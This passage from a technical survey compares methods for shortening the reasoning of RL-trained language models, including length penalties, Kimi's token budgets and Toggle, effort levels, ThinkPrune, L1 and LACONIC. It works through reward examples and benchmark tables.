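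*Think Dense, Not Long* calls a related problem the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose half of the rollouts are correct, the correct ones average 4,000 tokens, and each token in a correct answer adds a fixed penalty. Wrong answers have no length penalty, so they enter the group's average as if their length were zero, which brings the average down to 2,000. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is then 1,000 over the group's average, although it is shorter than the average correct answer. This lowers the advantage of every correct answer but doesn't change their ranking, because the same average is subtracted from each.

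The proposed method calculates two advantages and adds them. One depends only on correctness and compares all the rollouts. The other depends only on length, compares correct answers with one another, and shrinks in proportion to the share of rollouts that are correct. With a coefficient of 0.4, the three correct answers in the example would get +0.46, +0.33 and +0.21, instead of +0.41, +0.27 and +0.12. Their average is +0.33, the same as with no length penalty.

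On the 1.5B model that Arora and Zanette used, the method averaged 68.5% accuracy over four tests with 4,908 tokens. The same kind of training without a length penalty averaged 68.1% with 6,061 tokens. The original model scored 65.0%, but it is a less informative baseline because most of the gain over it came from reinforcement learning rather than the length penalty.

### Penalising steps

All of these rewards apply to a response as a whole. If a 6,000-token solution has 2,000 useful tokens followed by 4,000 of repetition, every token gets the same advantage. In *Stepwise Penalization*, Li and colleagues found that only about 4% of steps matter much. Their method, SWAP, calculates how far a correct response exceeds the median length of the correct ones, converts that excess into a total penalty, and divides it among the steps. The largest shares go to the steps that do least to raise the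 probability of the correct answer.

SWAP cut the 1.5B model's average response length across six tests of mathematics, science and programming by 56.3%, to 4,367 tokens, and raised accuracy from about 42% to 46.5%. In the same comparison, LASER-D had 44.0% accuracy with 6,201 tokens. SWAP's extra precision requires more computation in training, because the method calculates the probability of the correct answer after every step.

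*Know When to Stop*, the work on answer drift, looks for the same information in the text itself. Lee and colleagues split each response wherever the model states an answer. Training encourages the segments that lead to a right answer and discourages those that lead to a wrong one, so a model that finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one still gets credit for the first part.

Adding this to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.13% to 59.45%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The aim was to improve reasoning, not necessarily to shorten it. Lee and colleagues also tried adding a plain bonus for shorter correct answers to GRPO. Average accuracy barely changed, at 56.88%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. They found that the model trained with the bonus was less able to recover from a wrong intermediate answer.

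### The best length is often in the middle

Comparisons between these methods are hard to trust because the researchers used different models, data and numbers of training steps. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) kept the set-up fixed and varied the penalty. They trained many versions of three small models, using Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and other controls at a range of strengths, and plotted each version's accuracy against its average length.

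In most cases, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the token limit to 64,000 in a test on the 1.5B model, so truncation doesn't explain the decline. The shortest versions still did worse when every version had the same computing time, so their poor results weren't due to the amount of training.

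One length control sampled 16 responses and trained only on the shortest eight, but responses grew even longer than with no length control. Nohara and colleagues suspect this happened because the method filtered out long wrong answers, so training never discouraged them. This is also the main objection to DAPO's overlong filtering.

To find out why longer reasoning can lower accuracy, they sampled each problem many times and grouped the matching answers. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. Dispersion, which they call mode leakage, is the average share of samples that give any other answer. A small example shows how mode accuracy can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Suppose two versions of a model answer two problems ten times each:

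| Version | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Dispersion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium length | 9 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Long | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers | 55% | 100% | 45% |

The long version's most common answer is right on both problems, but its individual attempts differ from that answer more often. Nohara and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. As responses got longer, the accuracy of the most common answer (mode accuracy) kept rising after ordinary accuracy had stopped, and dispersion rose too. Very short responses were also often dispersed, but because the model hadn't converged on any answer.

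The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who takes a single answer does best near the peak, but a majority vote over many answers depends on mode accuracy and might still benefit from a model with longer, less consistent outputs.

The best penalty strength also depends on the problems. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, two of the three models were still gaining accuracy at the longest lengths Nohara and colleagues tried. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.3% to 21.5% across the range of lengths, so the penalty that gave it the best score on AIME 2024 was too strong for AIME 2025.

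## Length control in the Kimi models

Most experiments on rewarding shorter answers have used small models and narrow sets of problems. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has described how it controlled length in several generations of its much larger Kimi models. It first rewarded answers that were shorter than others to the same problem, then used token budgets, and by 2026 was training one model to reason at several levels of effort.

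### Kimi k1.5: a score for relative length

Kimi k1.5's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that the extra length improved accuracy, but that it took a lot of computation in training and use and was often more than people want. GRPO's division by response length probably didn't cause this growth, because Moonshot's published update formula doesn't include that step.

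The remedy scores each response by where its length falls between the shortest and the longest responses to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets λ and a wrong one gets min(0, λ), so a wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. (Here λ is the score of a single response, not a penalty coefficient.) Training multiplies the score by a fixed weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. For three responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the scores are:

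| Tokens | All three correct | Only the shortest wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The wrong answer in the last column still affects the other two because it sets the shortest length. Without it, the correct answers would get +0.5 and −0.5, and the pressure toward the shorter one would be twice as strong.

With a weight of 0.2, the total rewards in the last column are 0, 1.0 and 0.9, so the long correct answer scores well above the short wrong one. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones for any weight below 2, because a correct answer gets at least 1 minus half the weight and a wrong one gets at most zero. Like Arora and Zanette, Moonshot doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight has a small effect even when every answer is correct.

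As in Arora and Zanette's reward, only relative length counts, so correct answers of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens also get +0.5, 0 and −0.5. One very long response can shrink the differences in reward between the others. With lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 21,000 tokens, the first two answers get +0.5 and +0.45, so training only weakly favors the shorter one.

In preliminary experiments, the length penalty slowed the early part of training. Moonshot therefore trained without it at first, then applied it at constant strength for the rest of the run. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the formula penalizes long answers even when every answer is wrong. If all three answers in the table were wrong, they would get 0, 0 and −0.5, so training would discourage the longest attempt before the model had ever solved the problem. Moonshot's researchers also argue that a solution that includes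 a mistake and its correction is valuable in training because it teaches trial and error. Such solutions tend to be longer than direct ones, so a length penalty discourages them.

Kimi k1.5's training also used a technique called partial rollouts, which set a token budget for each round of training but did not encourage shorter responses. If a response reached the budget unfinished, the system saved it and continued it in the next round. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, for example, an 80,000-token response would take three rounds. This let a few very long responses finish without delaying all the others.

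### Making a long reasoner brief

Moonshot also wanted a version of k1.5 that reasoned briefly, and compared four ways to make one:

- Model merging averages the weights of the long-reasoning model and a brief one, with no further training.
- Shortest rejection sampling generates eight responses to each problem and trains the model to imitate the shortest correct one.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the shortest correct response to longer ones, including correct responses 1.5 times as long.
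- Long-to-short reinforcement learning adds a second round of training, with the length reward switched on and a much lower maximum response length.

The last method gave the best accuracy for the tokens it used. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the best conventional model in Moonshot's comparison, DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.2%. The lower maximum length may explain much of this result, since it penalised correct answers that exceeded it. However, the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the length reward.

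The brief model trailed the full long-reasoning model by far more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the long-reasoning model scored 77.5%, almost 17 points higher, but on MATH500 the gap was only 1.6 points (96.2% and 94.6%). The two models also differed in other parts of their training, so length may not account for the whole gap.

### Kimi K2: a budget for each type of task

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that answers without a long separate chain of thought. Moonshot trained it on a wider range of tasks, including creative writing and software engineering. Its researchers argue that longer responses can be worth the extra tokens on complex reasoning problems but often aren't on other tasks. During training, they therefore gave each response a token limit based on the type of task, and they cut off and penalized responses that exceeded it. DAPO's overlong filtering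 ignores cut-off responses instead of penalizing them.

Unlike k1.5's rule, this one doesn't favour the shorter of two equally good responses if both are within the budget. The developer also has to know roughly how long a good response to each type of task should be, and one type can include both easy and hard problems.

*Kimi K2* states that the budgets made the model significantly more token-efficient, but gives no measurements with this claim. The claim is plausible, but it's harder to guess how much accuracy the model lost on the hardest tasks of each type.

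### Kimi K2.5: switching the budget on and off

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often couldn't make use of more tokens when later allowed them, a side effect it calls "length overfitting." On complex problems, these models kept to the abbreviated reasoning they had learned under the budget.

Their solution, Toggle, alternates between two training phases, each lasting a set number of steps. In one phase, the model can write up to the general maximum length and earns the ordinary reward. In the other, a correct response earns its reward only if it fits within a budget for that problem. This budget applies only if the model's average accuracy on the problem is high enough, so a problem the model usually gets wrong has no budget in either phase.

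To set the budget, Moonshot takes a percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses at the start of training. If these were 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, for instance, the 50th percentile would give a budget of 8,000. Suppose the required accuracy is 60% and the model later writes four responses to this problem:

| Tokens | Answer | Reward with budget | Advantage with budget | Reward without budget | Advantage without budget |
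| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | right | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 7,000 | right | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 11,000 | right | 0 | −0.50 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 9,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.75 |

Three of the four answers are right, so the budget applies. In the budget phase, training discourages the 11,000-token solution as strongly as the wrong answer, but in the other phase it encourages the long solution. Averaged over the two phases, the long solution's advantage is −0.125 and the wrong answer's is −0.625, so training discourages the long solution much less overall. If the 7,000-token answer had also been wrong, accuracy would have been 50%, the budget would not have applied, and the long solution would have earned its full reward in both phases.

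The budget stays the same throughout training, so training stops pushing for shorter responses to a problem once they fit within it. But Xiaomi's median-based penalty and Kimi k1.5's score keep favoring shorter answers, however short they become.

Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It had evaluated that model with limits of 96,000 or 128,000 reasoning tokens on most reasoning tests, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Toggle cut output by 25–30% on average, with a negligible effect on scores. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, responses also got shorter on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and scores on both fell only marginally.

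These results are good evidence that Toggle saves tokens, but weaker evidence that it fixes length overfitting. Establishing that would require showing that the trained model gains as much from a larger budget as the original did. A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of the alternation, because a permanent budget with the same accuracy condition might have saved as many tokens.

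In Moonshot's published results on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science, the finished K2.5 averaged about 24,000 output tokens, compared with 29,000 for K2 Thinking, and scored higher on all seven. Although Toggle had shortened its output, K2.5 still wrote far more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, its strongest competitor on these tests, which averaged 14,000 tokens and scored higher on six. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison with Gemini is approximate, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

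*Kimi K2.5* describes a limit on steps instead of tokens for groups of agents. A main agent can divide a task among subagents that work at the same time. The limit counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the main agent takes one step to launch three subagents that need 5, 8 and 10 steps, 11 steps count toward the limit, although the agents took 24 in total. This limit encourages the agents to finish sooner, but they may produce more text overall.

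### Kimi K3: several lengths in one model

Moonshot trained its next model to reason at different lengths on request. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning covered general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, the company trained a separate teacher model for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of effort. It then distilled these nine teachers into one model by training it to imitate them.

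K2.5 offered an instant mode as well as a thinking mode. Moonshot AI's *Reasoning Effort* explains that K3 always reasons and that users choose low, high or max effort. Every K3 score in the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), came from max effort, so the scores give little evidence of how well K3's shorter reasoning works.

### How other laboratories train effort levels

Other developers have also moved from a single penalty to several levels of effort, and Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* compares their methods. DeepSeek's method for V4 resembles Moonshot's for K3. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for three modes, called "Non-think", "Think High" and "Think Max". Each specialist had its own maximum context length and length penalty, with a longer maximum context and a smaller penalty for Think Max than for Think High. DeepSeek then combined the specialists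 by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns from how likely the specialists would be to choose each token.

Think Max also comes with an instruction to use maximum effort. The same instruction wouldn't have the same effect on another model, because DeepSeek trained V4 to respond to it.

Thinking Machines Lab taught its Inkling model different levels of effort within the same reinforcement learning stage. Each prompt stated an effort level between 0 and 1, and training changed the price of a token to match. Raschka infers that the reward was roughly

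correct − λ(effort) · length

where λ falls as the effort level rises. Suppose a model can solve a problem 70% of the time with 2,000 tokens or 90% of the time with 12,000. At a low-effort price of 0.0001 per token, the brief approach earns 0.50 on average and the long one −0.30. At a high-effort price of 0.00001, they earn 0.68 and 0.78. The model can learn both approaches because the prompt shows which price applies. A single fixed price would have favoured one of them every time.

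NVIDIA relied more on imitation for Nemotron 3 Ultra. To create a medium-effort mode, NVIDIA trained the model on examples generated by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at medium effort. It then refined the mode through reinforcement learning with rewards adjusted for length, but only about 2.5% of the prompts at that stage were for medium effort. NVIDIA also trained the model to handle a hard limit on its reasoning, so a user can combine the mode with a token budget.

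### What the developers don't disclose

These accounts explain the design of each control but usually omit the numbers needed to reproduce it:

| Model | Published | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi k1.5 | Formula for the length score | Its weight in the reward, and when training switched it on |
| Kimi K2 | Budgets by type of task | The size of the budgets and of the penalty |
| Kimi K2.5 | Formula for Toggle | The accuracy threshold, the percentile and the length of each phase |
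| DeepSeek V4 | A different length penalty for each mode | How it calculates the penalties |
| Inkling | A token price that depends on effort | The exact reward formula and the prices |
| GPT-5.6 | A choice of effort settings | How OpenAI trained them |

The missing numbers matter because the effect of each formula depends heavily on them. With a weight of 0.01, Kimi k1.5's length score could change a reward by at most 0.005, but with a weight of 1 it could halve the reward for a correct answer. Toggle would affect only the longest solutions if the percentile were high, but would reject most of the correct answers the model first produced if it were low. Outside researchers can test these formulas, as some have done to see how k1.5's affects faithfulness, but they have to choose the settings themselves, so a poor result may come from settings Moonshot never used.

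## Teaching a model to keep to a token budget: ThinkPrune, L1 and LACONIC

Moonshot's token budgets are hard to judge because the company left out most of the numbers. Three smaller projects published their full methods, and each defines the budget differently. ThinkPrune limits the length of each response during training, L1 trains the model to follow a length stated in the prompt, and LACONIC limits the average length. All three have results for the same small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, so they are easier to compare than most methods.

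### ThinkPrune: cut first, then score

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains existing reasoning models further, with one change to the reward. It cuts each rollout at L tokens, then gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains a correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt also states the limit.

With L = 4,000, a correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 800 tokens or 3,900, but earns 0 if it takes 4,100. If all the rollouts for a problem are correct and within the limit, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

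Other parts of training can still shorten responses that already fit. GRPO's division by length gives each token of a short correct answer more weight, and a model whose responses vary in length is less likely to exceed the limit if its average is well below it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and its responses settled at about 2,000. When they replaced groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong, as DAPO does, length fell quickly and then rose again until responses used the full allowance.

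A limit that is too low can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose the model solves a problem within 2,000 tokens in only 2% of its attempts. With 16 rollouts, there is a 72% chance that all of them get zero reward, which makes every advantage zero too. If it solves the problem within 4,000 tokens in 20% of its attempts, that chance is only 3%. Training at 4,000 first should make short solutions more common, so that more groups contain a success when the limit drops. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that early in training with truncation, all 16 rollouts got zero reward on nearly half of the problems.

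Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. After each stage, they considered only saved versions of the model whose accuracy on two older AIME competitions had fallen by no more than a tenth from the original, and continued from the one with the shortest responses. The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Limit of 2,000 from the start | Limit lowered in stages to 2,000 |
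| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Staging helped both small models but not QwQ-32B, whose average response on AIME 2024 could fall from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply below that. The small models' benefit may come partly from extra training, because the staged versions went through three rounds instead of one. The first small model probably kept its accuracy because it had only been trained to imitate R1 and still had easy gains to make from reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points.

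ThinkPrune doesn't teach a model to stay within 2,000 tokens. In these tests, with 32,768 tokens allowed, the first model's staged version averaged 1,938 on MATH500 and 5,631 on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues see this as a strength, since the model still reasons at length about hard problems. But L is only a training setting, so a user who needs a guaranteed maximum still has to impose one at run time.

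Although the training problems were all mathematics, responses also became shorter in other subjects. On GPQA, the same model's average response fell from 10,072 tokens to 4,639, while accuracy rose from 32.7% to 34.2%. On MMLU, average length fell from 2,816 tokens to 1,243, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 48.3%.

ThinkPrune also did slightly better than Kimi k1.5's length reward when Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each. Both versions averaged 75.1% accuracy, but the ThinkPrune version averaged 4,832 tokens and the Kimi version 5,650. Moonshot never published the weight it gave that reward, so a different weight might have closed the gap.

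### L1: a target length in the prompt

Simply asking a model to think for a certain number of tokens doesn't work well. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on grade-school problems, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. It seemed to drift toward the length the problem needed, and its accuracy was the same at every budget.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained DeepScaleR-1.5B to follow such requests. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

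correct − α · |n − length|

with α = 0.0003. A response that misses its target by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3. A right answer still beats a wrong one of exactly the requested length unless it misses by more than 3,333 tokens, which is possible only near the ends of the range.

They called the result L1-Exact. They then trained it for another 120 steps to treat n as a maximum, which produced L1-Max. The reward for that stage was

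correct · clip(α · (n − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where clip turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. Liu and colleagues, who developed LASER-D, give L1's α for this version as 0.01. If the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens, the two versions reward responses as follows:

| Tokens | Answer | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | right | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2,000 | right | 0.70 | 1 |
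| 3,000 | right | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3,100 | right | 0.97 | 0 |
| 400 | wrong | −0.78 | 0 |
| 3,000 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Aggarwal and Welleck write that L1-Max's reward encourages the model to use fewer tokens when it can. At α = 0.01, it does so only within 50 tokens of the target. A correct answer gets the full reward if it is at least 50 tokens under the target and nothing if it is at least 50 over, so the rule is nearly the same as ThinkPrune's. At α = 0.0003, the reward for a correct answer would vary with length up to 1,667 tokens on either side of the target.

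### Filler in the exact version

An obvious flaw in L1-Exact's reward is that it encourages padding. The 400-token solution in the table earns 0.22, but the same solution followed by 2,600 tokens of harmless filler earns 1. Stopping as soon as the answer is clear lowers the reward almost as much as getting it wrong. The length penalty applies to wrong answers too, so training encourages the model to fill the requested length even when it can't solve the problem.

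Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that L1-Exact may use extra tokens on simple problems. Xiang and colleagues found evidence of this when they divided each model's average token use on hard problems by its average on easy ones. The ratio was 1.01 for L1-Exact and 1.36 for L1-Max, compared with 2.41 for the original DeepScaleR and 2.81 for a ThinkPrune model. L1 training therefore removed most of the original model's tendency to use more tokens on harder problems.

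Liu and colleagues, who developed LACONIC, tested L1-Exact on a standard set of mathematics problems. It wrote more than the original model, averaging 3,734 tokens compared with 3,019, and was less accurate, at 82.6% compared with 85.9%. The extra text may still serve a purpose, since Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in L1's 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. However, the reward is the same whether or not the checking is useful.

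### How well L1 kept to its targets

L1 was more accurate with longer budgets, and each doubling of length added roughly the same number of points. On AIME 2025, L1-Exact scored 12.3% with a target of 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a longer target, and L1-Max scored 11.9% and 21.5%. The original DeepScaleR, with no length control, scored 27.3%.

L1 was most impressive at short lengths. With about 720 tokens per response, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests, while a conventional model of the same size and family scored 41.0% with 752. L1-Max scored 47.8% with 816 tokens, and GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 45.6% with 840. L1-Exact did no better than the conventional small model at these lengths.

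On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%, or about 180 tokens for a target of 1,000. Another 500 training steps reduced this error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at long budgets, probably because the model could no longer exceed its target on the hardest problems.

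L1 controlled length less accurately outside mathematics. Its average length missed the target by 21% on tests of general reasoning and by 41% on MMLU, where the largest errors came at long targets. Accuracy still rose with the budget on GPQA and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The link was weaker on MMLU, which tests knowledge more than reasoning.

Other developers have adopted L1's rewards with longer budgets. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training for about 300 steps with the exact reward and then about 100 with the maximum one, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn.

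But longer targets need a smaller α. *CODA* (2026), a later study of how models allocate computation, retrained L1 with targets of up to 10,000 tokens and left α at 0.0003. With a target of 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of −1.4, while a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets 0. L1-Exact might therefore look worse in such a comparison than it would with a smaller α.

### LACONIC: a budget for the average

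LACONIC, which raises or lowers the penalty coefficient λ to keep the average length near a budget B, doesn't need a target in the prompt. Each response has a cost equal to its excess over the budget, as a fraction of the budget:

cost = max((length − B) / B, 0)

Its reward is then correct − λ · cost. Suppose B is 2,000, λ is currently 0.2, and the model writes four responses to a problem:

| Tokens | Answer | Cost | Reward | Advantage |
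| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | right | 0 | 1 | +0.69 |
| 1,800 | right | 0 | 1 | +0.69 |
| 3,600 | right | 0.8 | 0.84 | +0.34 |
| 3,000 | wrong | 0.5 | −0.10 | −1.71 |

GRPO calculates the advantages and updates the model as usual. Training then adjusts λ. These responses average 2,400 tokens, 20% over budget. If the whole batch had that average, a step size of 0.01 would raise λ to 0.202.

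The 1,200-token response helps lower the average that controls λ, but it gets no higher reward than the 1,800-token one. Liu and colleagues tried letting the cost go below zero for responses under the budget, which follows more directly from a constraint on the average, but training became unstable. On one small model, accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8% and responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens, although the model later recovered.

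The cap on λ depends on M, the length of the longest response allowed. A wrong answer within the budget B earns 0, so a correct answer of length M scores higher only if λ is below B / (M − B). With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, that limit is 0.6. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the final model's accuracy is within B/M of the best possible for the budget. They call this guarantee conservative. With B = 2,000 and M = 4,000, it allows a loss of 50 percentage points, so it gives little information about real performance.

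The experiments are more informative. Liu and colleagues compared LACONIC with the other methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B, averaging over four mathematics tests with up to 32,000 tokens per response:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 51.1% | 5,176 | 8,140 |
| Ordinary GRPO, responses cut at 4,000 tokens | 48.4% | 3,484 | 6,122 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | 4,138 |
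| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 2,979 |
| ThinkPrune, in stages to 2,000 | 49.7% | 2,819 | 4,598 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 3,976 |

LACONIC more than halved the average response length and lost less than one point of accuracy. The average still exceeded 2,000 tokens because the budget applies to the mix of problems used in training, and competition problems made up a large part of this test average. Lowering the budget shortened responses without changes to other settings. With B = 1,000, the model averaged 1,643 tokens and 47.1% accuracy. Varying the step size tenfold made little difference.

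Liu and colleagues then held λ constant for comparison, with B = 1,000:

| λ | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adjusted during training | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The adjustable coefficient gave a much better result than any of the three constants. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) suggests a reason. Early in training, the shorter responses to a problem tended to be the correct ones, so the length penalty and the reward for correctness both favored them. That link weakened as responses got shorter, but a constant penalty continued to favor shorter responses. Larger constants also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. LACONIC lowers the penalty once the average length meets the budget, but it adjusts only to length, so if the budget is too low for the problems, λ will keep rising toward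 its maximum even as accuracy falls.

Small differences in these tables may be noise. At λ = 0.001, the penalty is almost zero, yet the model scored 1.6 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could have magnified the penalty, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The 0.6-point gap between LACONIC and ThinkPrune is too small to show which is more accurate.

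LACONIC reduced accuracy more on a larger model. Qwen3-8B scored 55.0% with 2,042 tokens after ordinary GRPO and 52.2% with 1,096 after LACONIC, although L1-Max scored slightly lower than LACONIC and used more tokens. On GPQA, LSAT questions and MMLU, the small model's responses were 44% shorter after LACONIC than after ordinary GRPO, and its average accuracy was 0.6 points lower. This is weak evidence that the model kept its other abilities, because it scored 27% on GPQA, where guessing would get about 25%.

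### How much the short context explains

Ordinary GRPO, in the second row of the table comparing the methods, made DeepScaleR's responses a third shorter even though its reward has no length term. All these runs cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens, whereas DeepScaleR's original training allowed up to 24,000. The lower limit could account for much of the reduction that researchers credit to their length rewards.

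Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested this directly. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and a 4,000-token context, rewarding only correctness, and compared it with published methods on five mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 52.4% | 5,118 |
| Ordinary GRPO, 4,000-token context | 53.6% | 3,775 |
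| ThinkPrune, limit of 4,000 | 53.4% | 4,004 |
| L1-Max | 48.0% | 1,828 |

The short context alone gave shorter responses than ThinkPrune and about the same accuracy. To see why, Wang and colleagues took responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the original model and cut them at 4,000. About 29% of the correct ones were then marked wrong, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the last few steps. A short context therefore works as a hidden length penalty, with the reward for a correct response dropping from 1 to 0 at the limit.

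It also creates the noise that DAPO's developers tried to remove, since training discourages good reasoning that exceeds the token limit. In Wang and colleagues' run, accuracy became erratic and gradually declined as training continued. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%, while the average response shrank from 4,860 tokens to 1,515.

Their remedy uses no length reward. In correct responses, it sets the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps in which the model was least confident. In failed responses, it does the same for the 30% in which the model was most confident, to protect sound reasoning that truncation had cut short. The method reached 54.5% accuracy with 3,407 tokens. Choosing the steps at random gave almost the same length but only 53.4% accuracy, so the choice of steps seems to matter more for accuracy than for length.

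The two studies found opposite effects of the short context on accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.2 points on mathematics, and Liu and colleagues a loss of 2.7. The gain may come partly from Wang and colleagues' testing limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off responses and so hurt the original model most. Liu and colleagues' limit of 32,000 tokens probably measures the original model's ability more fairly. Wang and colleagues also chose which saved version to report by its accuracy and length on AIME 2024, one of their five tests.

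This finding affects the three methods differently. ThinkPrune works by imposing a short limit, and Wang and colleagues' baseline applies nearly the same rule without stating the limit in the prompt. Their result therefore suggests that ThinkPrune's savings come from the limit and that its first stage needs nothing else. Liu, Dong and colleagues reached a similar view by using truncation as the only length penalty and improving the training algorithm. They normalised advantages better, allowed more room to reinforce unlikely tokens and replaced uninformative groups. This shortened responses by more than 70% while keeping the original accuracy. They argue that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty.

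The same trained L1 model writes about 500 tokens or about 3,600 depending on the prompt. Only the length reward could have produced that behavior, so the short context can't explain L1's main result. Aggarwal and Welleck also compared L1 with a version of DeepScaleR trained with a 4,000-token context and no length target. L1-Exact scored about one point below that version, and L1-Max matched it.

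LACONIC's headline figure needs the largest correction because most of the saving came from the short context alone. On DeepScaleR, the short context removed 1,692 of the 2,714 tokens saved, or 62%, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B it accounted for 72%. Compared with ordinary GRPO at the same context length, LACONIC still made responses 29% shorter on DeepScaleR, with accuracy 1.9 points higher, and 40% shorter on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with accuracy 0.1 points higher.

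Better evidence would come from training with the original long context, once with a length term and once without. Xiang and colleagues trained ALP on DeepScaleR with a context of 16,384 tokens, and responses still became about half as long, although few could have hit that limit. This suggests that a length term can shorten reasoning without a tight cap, but they didn't report a run at the same context length with no penalty.

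## Budgets at run time: thinking limits, effort settings and agents

A model trained to be brief can still write a very long response, so anyone who needs a firm maximum has to set it at run time. The simplest run-time controls stop the model at a fixed number of tokens. Others show it how many tokens remain, or raise or lower its effort without fixing the length.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

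Stating a length in the prompt had little effect on early reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), prompts told DeepSeek-R1 to finish reasoning within 100 tokens of a budget, which ranged from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model wrote about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget was. L1 solved this problem with extra training, but *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a way to control length at run time, called budget forcing.

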